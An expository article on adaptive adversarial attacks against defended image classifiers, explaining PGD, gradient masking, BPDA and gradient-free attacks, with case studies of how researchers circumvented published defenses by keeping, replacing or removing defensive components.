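# Adaptive attacks on defended neural networks: when evaluators keep, replace, remove or go around a defensive component

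## Adversarial attacks, defended networks and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer for it. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network takes in the pixel values of a picture, scores every label on a fixed list, and chooses the label with the highest score. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the field's standard example, a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly and the altered copy wrongly, although the two look the same to a person. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, even networks trained on different pictures.

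Many of the defenses that researchers have since proposed keep an existing classifier, the base network, and add a defensive component to it. The component may be a filter that cleans the image first, an altered layer, or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The full defense is the complete system with every component running. An evaluator who tests it with an attack must decide how the attack should treat the component, and that decision can change the result substantially. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested lightweight filters, including JPEG compression, on pages that an AI agent takes in at full resolution. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the JPEG filter, and 8.3% against one who knew about it and attacked through it. The sample was only 60 pages and the margins are wide (28.3 to 51.7 and 1.7 to 16.7), but they do not overlap.

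### What the attacker may change and may know

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example in terms of an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a classifier that assigns it the label $c(x)$. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example if the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is small and $c(x') \neq y$. The perturbation limit, $\varepsilon$, is the largest distance that counts as small. The most common distance measure is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.031 lets the attacker shift each value by up to about 8 of 256 brightness levels. The other common choice, the $\ell_2$ norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole image.

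A robustness figure means very little unless the limit on the perturbation is stated. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5 the attacker can turn any picture into a plain gray rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guess. The distance measures also match only roughly what people notice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) observe in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is invisible to a viewer but counts as a large change pixel by pixel. Carlini and colleagues accept that the measures are imperfect but still use them, arguing that a network that fails under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

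The rules also specify what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defense. If the defense draws random numbers when it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. This setting follows an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against attackers who are unaware of the defense as a bare minimum, of very limited use as evidence.

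### Projected gradient descent

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input's pixels to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel would raise the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest use of this information, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once, by the full $\varepsilon$, in the direction of the gradient's sign. A step of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed the label that GoogLeNet, then a well-known classifier, gave to a photograph. They explain that such a small step can be enough because its effects add up across many inputs.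 Suppose a unit in the network takes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of average size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, changes too small to see shift the sum by 10.5.

One step is crude, because the gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighborhood of the picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

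$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The projection operator $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any image outside the limit to the nearest permitted one. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it does this separately for each pixel. A pixel that starts at 0.500 with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ may range from 0.469 to 0.531, so if four steps of 0.01 carry it to 0.540, the projection returns it to 0.531. PGD is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Evaluators usually run PGD several times from random starting points inside the limit, in case one run gets stuck.

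### Where a component sits

Write the base network as $f$ and a filter in front of it as $g$. The full defense is then the composition $f(g(x))$: the picture goes through the filter, and the network sees only $z = g(x)$. PGD needs the gradient with respect to the original pixels, and the chain rule splits it into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

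The right-hand factor is the base network's own gradient, evaluated at the filtered picture. The left-hand factor, the Jacobian $J_g$, describes how each output pixel of the filter changes with each input pixel. If $g$ rounds pixel values to a coarse scale, a tiny change in the input nearly always leaves the output unchanged, so $J_g$ and the product are both zero. PGD then stays at its starting point. The base network may be as easy to fool as before, and its gradient may still be very useful to an attacker, but the zero Jacobian stops that gradient from reaching the pixels the attacker controls.

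JPEG compression, cropping and denoising all sit before the network in this way. Stochastic activation pruning sits inside the network, where it randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero, and its factor appears partway along the chain. A component placed after the network works on the scores, for example by rounding them or cutting them off at a threshold, and its factor multiplies the factors of everything before it. A detector beside the network examines the input separately, and the full defense returns the network's label only if the detector does not flag the input. The label does not pass through the detector, so the classifier's gradient has no factor for it, and an attacker who follows only that gradient may produce images that fool the classifier but trigger the detector.

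### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated limit. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Mądry and colleagues popularized the term, using it for accuracy under PGD with a fixed step. Ideally, evaluators would know the true robust accuracy, a stricter measure that counts only the share of test inputs for which no permitted change produces a wrong label.

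The two differ in one direction only. When an attack turns up an adversarial example for some image, the matter is settled, since the example exists and anyone can check it. When the attack comes back with nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have been poor. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this formally. The true adversarial risk takes the worst loss over all permitted images $x'$, and the measured risk takes the loss at the one image $a(x)$ that the attack $a$ returns:

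$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \ell(x', y)\right], \qquad \hat{R}_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(a(x), y)\right], \qquad \hat{R}_a \le R.$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, true robust accuracy is $1 - R$ and measured robust accuracy is $1 - \hat{R}_a$, so the measured figure is never lower than the true one. Uesato and colleagues call the gap $R - \hat{R}_a$ the network's obscurity to that attack. Ordinary test accuracy has no such upward bias. Its error averages out as the evaluator adds test images, but obscurity does not.

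A stronger attack can reduce a defense's measured accuracy to zero. Uesato and colleagues recorded 75% for a denoising filter on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under the earlier style of evaluation, and 0% under their own stronger attack. For a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, tested on the small pictures in CIFAR-10, the earlier figure was 47% and the new bound was only "below 47%". The two defenses can't be ranked by these numbers because the datasets and attack limits differ. But a reader could not have told from the 75% and 47% alone which defense would hold up under the stronger attack.

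Mądry and colleagues offer some support for relying on PGD to find whatever adversarial examples exist. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They read this as a sign that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they allowed that isolated worse cases might exist. However, their networks had no added components to interfere with the gradient, and the finding does not carry over to networks that do. Unlike an attack, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommended such proofs where available, but in 2019 these mostly required networks built for the purpose and covered only the specific images tested.

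So for most defended networks, the evaluator has one upper bound on robust accuracy for each attack tried, and the lowest is the most informative. Counting an image as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it gives an even lower valid bound. An evaluator can differentiate through a defensive component exactly, replace it with an approximation, leave it out, or use a method that needs no gradients. Approximating or omitting the component produces an attack surrogate, a modified copy of the full defense used only to generate candidate images. Each choice leads to a different search and so to a different upper bound on the same true robust accuracy, provided that the evaluator scores the candidates on the full defense. Accuracy measured on the surrogate is not an upper bound on the defense's robust accuracy, because the surrogate is a different network.

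Standard attack packages are of limited help. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks with no settings to tune, as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. A fixed ensemble is not adaptive, because its designers chose its attacks before the defense under test existed. Evaluation practice also remains uneven. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues complain of unverified attack code, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets.

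### Gradient masking

The most common reason for a large gap is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not help an attack even though adversarial examples exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients, and gave the example of replacing the network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists ways a gradient can be useless: too small, too noisy, or pointing in the wrong direction.

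*Practical Black-Box Attacks* describes a network trained on adversarial examples of size 0.15 and attacked at size 0.3. Examples built from the network's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples built on a separate substitute network fooled it 38.54% of the time. The network was still vulnerable to examples that its own gradients did not lead to. Training at size 0.3 instead reduced both rates to about 1%, which looks much more like real resistance at that size.

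That masking arose in training. Athalye and colleagues studied masking that the design of a defense makes unavoidable. They called it obfuscated gradients and distinguished three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because some operation has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it past 0.70 adds a seventh 1. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Athalye and colleagues devised BPDA for such cases. It runs the real component forward and uses a smooth stand-in for the gradient. Shattering can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on voting data, and traced them to floating-point arithmetic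 in models whose confidence had reached exactly 1 for one label and 0 for the other.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One defense rescales each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it at random to 331. An attacker who uses a single random draw fits the image to a size and position that will not recur, and the gradient may be wrong for the next draw. Attackers deal with this by averaging gradients over many draws, a technique known as EOT.

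Gradients can vanish or explode when a computation has many steps. PixelDefend uses a generative model to rebuild the input image step by step into a nearby, more probable image before classifying it. Differentiating through this process is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, because the chain rule multiplies one factor per step. The product of a hundred factors is about 0.00003 if each is 0.9 and about 14,000 if each is 1.1, and a gradient that small or large gives an attacker little guidance on how to change the image next.

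Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the rules set in each defense's own paper, new attacks circumvented six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and one partially, Defense-GAN, which kept 55%. Some of the six were tested without the adversarial training that their creators had proposed to combine with them, and one was a detection method that its creators said they had not meant as a defense. Nine papers from a single conference can't establish a failure rate for defenses in general, but they show how easily specialists could mistake masking for robustness. The other two defenses both used adversarial training, which changes the network's weights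 by training it on attacked images, and the new attacks did not overturn the claims made for either.

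## Deciding whether to keep, replace, remove or go around each component

When a component's gradients are useless, an evaluator can choose among several remedies, but a remedy that works for a JPEG filter can ruin an attack on a modified layer deep inside the network. Carlini and colleagues gave case-by-case advice on this choice, as did Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most of that advice depends on five facts about each component, which an evaluator can record before writing any attack code.

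### Five facts and four options

A component's position affects whether the evaluator can leave it out of the attack. A filter in front of the network changes every later computation, so an attack that omits it works on different images from the ones the network will classify. A component after the scores changes only how the system uses them, and the evaluator can often drop it with little effect on the attack.

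The evaluator tests whether a component has usable gradients by computing the gradient, taking a few steps along it and checking whether the loss rises. Some components have usable derivatives that nobody has computed, because the designers wrote the code in a library without automatic differentiation. Others return a gradient at every point, but it is accurate only over a distance too short to be useful.

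The evaluator also notes whether the component draws new random numbers each time it runs. If it does, the attack will have to average over many draws.

The evaluator can next check whether a component's output resembles its input by measuring the distance between them on a sample of images. If a denoising filter returns nearly the same picture, an attack can compute gradients as if the filter did nothing. The designers' description of the filter is not enough to establish this. ME-Net, a defense that discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest, appeared to be such a filter. When Tramèr and colleagues checked one version on CIFAR-10, the output was roughly the picture with the pixels still missing.

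Finally, the evaluator checks whether the component affects the defense's decisions by running the defense with and without it and counting how many labels change. An operation such as $\log(\exp(y))$ returns $y$ and changes no label, but its rounding errors can ruin the gradient.

| Option | What the attack runs forward | Source of the gradient | Facts that favor it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
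| Keep the component exactly | The real component | Its own derivative | Usable gradients, at any position | A long or unstable computation spoils the derivative |
| Replace it on the backward pass | The real component | A differentiable stand-in, often the identity | No usable gradients; output close to the input or to a known smooth function; labels depend on it | The stand-in points the wrong way |
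| Remove it from the attack surrogate | Everything except the component | The remaining parts | Blocked or unstable gradients; labels change little without it | Candidates fail once the component is back |
| Go around it with a gradient-free attack | The full defense | None, only outputs | No usable gradients and no good stand-in; labels depend on it; little randomness | Many queries; outputs too coarse or too noisy to guide the search |

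More than one option can suit the same component. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a defender who takes an undefended network and rounds its final scores very finely. Every gradient is then zero or undefined, but an attacker can still estimate slopes from differences between scores, or delete the rounding step, which takes less computation. Tramèr and colleagues generally prefer the attack closest to plain gradient descent, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. An evaluator can also combine options in one surrogate, for instance by keeping a filter and removing an operation on the scores.

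### Scoring on the full defense

Whether the evaluator keeps, replaces, removes or goes around a component, a candidate image counts as a success only if the full defense gives it a wrong label. The image must also lie within the perturbation limit around the original, measured on the pixels that enter the system, not on a filter's output. If the defense uses randomness, the evaluator scores the image with new random draws, not the ones the attack used.

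This rule makes it legitimate to alter the defense, because a badly chosen surrogate cannot produce a false break. At worst, it wastes effort and leaves the measured accuracy too high, so evaluators are free to experiment.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier that draws 10 random internal samples for each label. They used 100 samples while generating candidate images, which made the gradient more stable, and then tested the images on the original classifier with 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

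### What the attacker may know

An attacker needs knowledge of the defense to build a surrogate. The threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, specifies how much of that knowledge the attacker has. With white-box access, the attacker can keep, replace or remove any component. An attacker who can only send queries doesn't have the weights needed to compute the network's gradients, and must rely on gradient-free attacks or on transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on another network.

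A white-box attacker may still choose a gradient-free attack, because the threat model limits what the attacker knows and how far the picture may change but doesn't prescribe a method. Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to computing effort, since they see few reasonable threat models under which an attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. The attacker must still stay within the stated perturbation limit. If designers claim robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, examples that are small only under another distance measure may be worth publishing, but they don't refute the claim.

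Designers sometimes want to keep part of a defense secret. Carlini and colleagues accept this only if the defender can easily replace the secret after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A secret component will usually fail the first condition, because replacing a trained filter means training and testing another one.

Even a small fixed secret can fail the second. Suppose the defender adds one fixed random vector $v$ to the network's output. The attacker can query a single input $x$, compute $f(x)$ from the known weights, and subtract it from the observed output $f(x) + v$ to learn $v$ for all later queries.

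Random numbers drawn anew for each query meet both conditions, because the system replaces them at every run and learning one draw doesn't help predict the next. The attacker can still sample from the same distribution while building candidates. An evaluator should therefore assume the attacker knows any secret component, but not the random draws used for scoring.

### Thirteen defenses and two pieces of advice

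Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-examined thirteen defenses published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample. The designers of all thirteen had claimed white-box robustness, and the new attacks stayed within the threat models used for those claims.

The four researchers circumvented all thirteen defenses, though "circumvented" covers a range of outcomes in this study. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% or close to it for several defenses, while one kept 43.9%, about the same as its base network without the defense. The designers of twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

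Tramèr and colleagues mainly criticize how designers evaluated their defenses, since known techniques were enough to build every attack. They write that nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, although the paper's case studies describe at least three defenses whose designers had not. Designers who did try them often copied an attack that had worked against an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one.

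Two of the study's recurring themes affect the choice of surrogate and seem at first to conflict. Theme T1 is to attack the full defense or "a function close to" it, including every component if possible, especially preprocessors. Theme T2 is to find the one or two parts whose failure would make the whole defense fail and attack only those, so an evaluator who followed it would leave out much of what T1 includes.

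Tramèr and colleagues used T1 against seven of the thirteen defenses and T2 against six. They used both against four of these, including the sparse Fourier transform and error correcting codes. They used T2 but not T1 against EMPIR.

### The sparse Fourier transform

The sparse Fourier defense targets attacks under the $\ell_0$ measure, which counts how many pixels have changed, regardless of how much each one changed. A preprocessor expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients, and rebuilds an approximate picture from them. It repeats this several times, then passes the result to a classifier trained on pictures rebuilt this way.

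The designers left the preprocessor out of the attack. They built adversarial examples on the base classifier, ran them through the preprocessor, and found that the classifier now labeled most of them correctly. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with up to 55 changed pixels. Their test followed the scoring rule, so the figure was a valid but very loose upper bound. Earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit, which was a warning sign that the claimed accuracy was too high.

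Tramèr and colleagues put the preprocessor back. They wrote it in a library with automatic differentiation, which was easy because every operation already had a usable derivative. They then ran an existing $\ell_0$ attack on the combined function $f(g(x))$. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

They did not report robust accuracy after the attack, so it can't be compared directly with the 75%. But a median of 14.8 means that about half of the attacked images were misclassified after changes to fewer than 15 pixels. Accuracy at the 55-pixel limit therefore can't be much above 50% and is probably far lower.

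### Error correcting codes

This defense gives each label a codeword, a row of ones and zeros, and trains a separate network to predict each position in the row. The system returns the label whose codeword best matches the predictions. The designers hoped that an example that fooled one network would not fool the others. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ and nearly 40% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The 40% figure can't be right, because at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ an attacker can turn every picture the same solid gray.

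Here the designers had kept too much in the attack. Each network ended in a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. To compute the loss, the code then took a logarithm, applied another normalizing step, and took a second logarithm. The whole chain is mathematically differentiable, but the sigmoid's derivative, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at $z = 20$. In 32-bit arithmetic $\sigma(20)$ rounds to exactly 1, so a program that uses this formula returns a derivative of zero.

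Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm that merged the predictions, and replaced the loss with one that compares raw scores. This reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels, ran each attack five times from different starting points, and accepted any successful image found during a run. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The networks and their codewords, the core idea of the defense, stayed in the surrogate throughout. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so raising or lowering a raw score moves the prediction in the same direction. This helps explain why the candidates worked on the full defense.

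### EMPIR

EMPIR combines three networks and returns the label chosen by majority vote. One network computes at full numerical precision, and the other two store each weight and intermediate value in 2 or 4 bits. Its designers attacked the ensemble with 40 steps of PGD, using an approximate derivative for the low-precision layers, and reported 13.5% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Tramèr and colleagues kept all three networks but dropped the vote. Their surrogate averages the probabilities that the networks assign to each label, and 100 steps of PGD on that average reduced accuracy to 1.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. An image altered by at most 0.031 is also within the designers' larger limit of 0.1, so 1.5% is an upper bound on accuracy at that limit too.

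EMPIR shows why attacks must be scored on the full defense. It takes a vote among three networks, while the surrogate averages their probabilities, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that these are not equivalent. Suppose there are only two labels, and the networks give the wrong one probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0. The wrong label wins the vote two to one, but its average is 0.37, so the surrogate would count the attack as a failure. With probabilities of 1, 0.45 and 0.45, the wrong label loses the vote but averages 0.63, so the surrogate would count the attack as a success. Accuracy measured on the surrogate could therefore be too high or too low.

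### How the two themes fit together

In all three cases, the surrogate kept the parts essential to classification. The Fourier preprocessor determines the picture the classifier receives, so it had to stay. The sigmoids, the logarithm and the vote came after those parts, and the attackers could drop them and still produce candidates that fooled the complete system. T1 is best understood as requiring the surrogate to respond to changes in the picture much as the full defense does. T2 then allows any simplification that preserves that response.

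However, Tramèr and colleagues changed more than the components. They also changed the loss for error correcting codes and ran more steps against EMPIR. The results prove that the adversarial examples exist, but they don't show how much of each drop in accuracy came from the choice of surrogate.

The two themes conflict when a component both spoils the gradient and determines the label. Removing it would produce a very different network, and keeping it leaves PGD without a useful gradient. If no good replacement is available, the remaining option is to go around the component, as in the fourth row of the table.

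### How gradient-free attacks work

A gradient-free attack sends pictures through the full defense and looks only at the outputs. Some of these attacks use the outputs to estimate a gradient and then run PGD with it. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES). NES replaces the loss at a single picture $x$ with the average loss over noisy copies of it, $\mathbb{E}[L(x + \sigma\delta)]$, where $\delta$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets how strong the noise is.

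Written out as an integral, this average multiplies the loss at each point by the density of the cloud there. Moving $x$ moves only the cloud, so the derivative acts on the density and never on the loss. For Gaussian noise this gives

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L(x+\sigma\delta)] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,L(x+\sigma\delta)] \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,\big[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\big].$$

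The attack draws $n$ random directions $u_i$, measures the loss one step forward and one step back along each, and weights each direction by the difference. The loss doesn't need to be differentiable or even continuous. The estimate depends heavily on the width $\sigma$, which scales the steps. If the loss is shaped like a staircase and each pair of steps lands on a single stair, the differences are zero and the estimate is as useless as the exact gradient. If $\sigma$ is large enough for the sampled points to cover many stairs, the estimate picks up the overall slope.

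Estimating gradients from a network's outputs takes many queries. An attack that uses $N$ queries per gradient and is limited to $Q$ queries in total can take $Q/N$ steps. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, trying to make it output a randomly chosen wrong label. With access to all the probabilities, they succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, they succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. With labels alone, they succeeded on 90%, with a median of 2.7 million queries. For comparison, a 100-step PGD attack runs the network forward and backward 100 times.

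Another family of attacks uses no gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attack begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering the pixel values in each by the full $\varepsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position and shifts each color channel inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ from the original. It keeps the change only if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label shrinks.

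Each trial uses one query, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule over 10,000 trials. In an image 32 pixels wide, squares that initially cover 5% of the area shrink from 7 pixels across to 1.

Because the search only compares losses, zero or misleading gradients don't affect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that such gradients can still affect attacks that estimate gradients from small differences. Their convergence proof covers only a variant of the method, on smooth losses, so it doesn't apply to a network with discontinuous outputs.

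Both families depend on scores that change informatively from one query to the next. A defender can remove that information by rounding or thresholding the output. Attacks that use only the label still work, but they need many more queries. Carlini and colleagues say that over 100,000 queries is not unusual for a black-box attack.

Randomness also causes trouble, because a lucky draw looks like progress. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) tested one randomized ensemble with the Square attack. The ensemble kept 78.61% accuracy, even though they averaged each comparison over 20 runs. A gradient attack that averaged 20 gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 48.81%.

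### k-winners-take-all

Most networks apply a simple function to the outputs of each layer, such as one that sets negative values to zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces this function with one that keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the others to zero. For a layer with $N$ outputs, $k = \lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed fraction.

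In a layer with four outputs and $k = 2$, the values (0.20, 1.50, 1.39, 1.40) become (0, 1.50, 0, 1.40). If a tiny change in the picture raises the third value to 1.41, the result is (0, 1.50, 1.41, 0). When many layers do this, the network's predictions jump constantly as the picture changes. The designers intended these jumps to deprive attackers of useful gradients.

The Fourier preprocessor also keeps the largest $k$ values in a list, and ordinary gradient descent through it worked without difficulty, so an evaluator can't tell from the formula whether the gradients are usable. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of a k-winners-take-all network along a random direction, and it stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again within a 0.1% change to the input. A gradient computed on one of those plateaus is accurate only up to the plateau's edge. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss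 fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

The designers had claimed 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with standard training and 50.0% for one trained on adversarial examples. They had used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest gradient-free attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design but different random starting weights can differ greatly internally. The best transfer attacks usually succeed on fewer than half of the images, so such an attack could hardly have refuted a claim of 50%.

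Their own attack averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, with noise as wide as the 8/255 limit, so that each gradient estimate covered many plateaus. Accuracy fell to 0% for the plain network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. They say the method estimates gradients from finite differences, but their printed formula averages the network's own gradients at the perturbed points. Either version requires about two million evaluations per image.

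AutoAttack did less well. It combines Square, limited to 5,000 queries, with three gradient-based attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on a k-winners-take-all network that classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly. One of the gradient-based attacks failed on every image. The other two reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square alone reduced it to 20.44%, and all four together reduced it to 18.50%. This last figure, rounded to 19%, is the one usually compared with the later result of 0%.

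The gap shows that a fixed package of attacks can remove most of the robustness a defense falsely claims and still leave a figure that looks like partial robustness. It doesn't show that averaging over a wide cloud is better than random search with the same number of evaluations, because the adaptive attack used about 400 times as many as Square. The two teams also may not have tested the same network, since Croce and Hein give the designers' claim as 52.4%, not 50.0%.

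The defended network did not have even partial robustness. Tramèr and colleagues note that the same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy at this limit after ordinary adversarial training, so adding k-winners-take-all had made it much weaker. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples to train on, and the masked gradients had kept the designers' attack from finding them too. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether ordinary gradient descent would succeed with a fraction of the computation if it used a smooth approximation to k-winners-take-all.

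## Replacing a component on the backward pass only

JPEG compression rounds away fine detail, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient, but the compressed image still looks much like the original. BPDA exploits this resemblance by replacing the component's derivative with that of a simpler function.

### The identity case

If a filter $g$ returns nearly its input, the attacker can set its Jacobian $J_g$ in the chain rule to the identity matrix, which leaves

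$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

At each step the attacker filters the current image, computes the base network's gradient at the filtered version, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered image.

A filter that rounds to the nearest 0.1 never moves a value by more than 0.05, but its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so treating the derivative as 1 is mathematically wrong. The approximation makes sense only over larger changes in the input. Suppose an attack raises every pixel by 0.06, and the pixels start at random positions between the rounding boundaries. About 60% of them cross a boundary, so their outputs jump by 0.1, and the other outputs don't change. The average output rises by about 0.06, as it would under the identity. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that although each gradient is imperfect, the gradients averaged over many steps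 still lead to an adversarial example.

The method comes from neural network training. A quantized network stores its values at a few fixed levels, so a small change to a weight usually changes nothing, and the gradient that training needs vanishes. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) credits Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) with the remedy, the straight-through estimator, which replaces the missing derivative with a substitute. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) calls the resulting gradients "fake gradients" and lists adversarial attacks among their uses. Identity substitution is the same method, except that the attacker adjusts pixels instead of weights.

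For example, a filter rounds both numbers in an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ to the nearest 0.1, giving $z = (z_1, z_2)$. A classifier then computes the score $2z_1 - z_2 - 0.65$ and gives the correct label when the score is positive. The original input $x = (0.52, 0.31)$ becomes $z = (0.5, 0.3)$, which scores 0.05, so the label is correct. The attacker may change each number in $x$ by up to $\varepsilon = 0.06$.

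The true gradient is zero, so an attack that uses it never changes the input. Suppose the attacker instead attacks a copy without the rounding, which gives the original input a score of 0.08. The gradient of the copy's score is $(2, -1)$, so the attack lowers the first input and raises the second, and changing each by $s$ lowers the score by $3s$. At $s = 0.027$ the copy's score is −0.001. The copy now misclassifies the input, so the attack stops at $(0.493, 0.337)$. The filter rounds this back to $(0.5, 0.3)$, and the full defense still gives a score of 0.05.

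An attack with identity substitution moves in the same direction but uses the real score to check the result. One step of 0.06 gives $(0.46, 0.37)$, which rounds to $(0.5, 0.4)$ and scores −0.05, so the label is now wrong. Only the change to the second input affected the score, because it crossed the rounding boundary at 0.35. The first input would have had to fall below 0.45 to have an effect.

The attack on the copy failed only because it stopped too early. The classifier in this example is linear, so going on to the full 0.06 would have found the same image. In a real network the gradient also changes from one image to the next, and an attack on the copy computes it at $x$ rather than at $g(x)$, the input the classifier receives. Testing the copy can also make the rounded classifier look weaker than it is. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the attacker can still fool the copy, but no permitted input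 lowers the real score, so the rounded classifier is robust at that limit.

### Inner layers, and why the real component runs forward

A component inside the network needs the general form of BPDA. Suppose layer $i$ has no useful derivative. The attacker finds a differentiable function $s$ whose outputs roughly match those of layer $i$, and uses its Jacobian when the chain rule reaches that layer. For a network of $j$ layers, with $a$ as the input that layer $i$ receives,

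$$\nabla_x L \approx J_1^{\top}\cdots J_{i-1}^{\top}\; J_s(a)^{\top}\; J_{i+1}^{\top}\cdots J_j^{\top}\,\nabla L.$$

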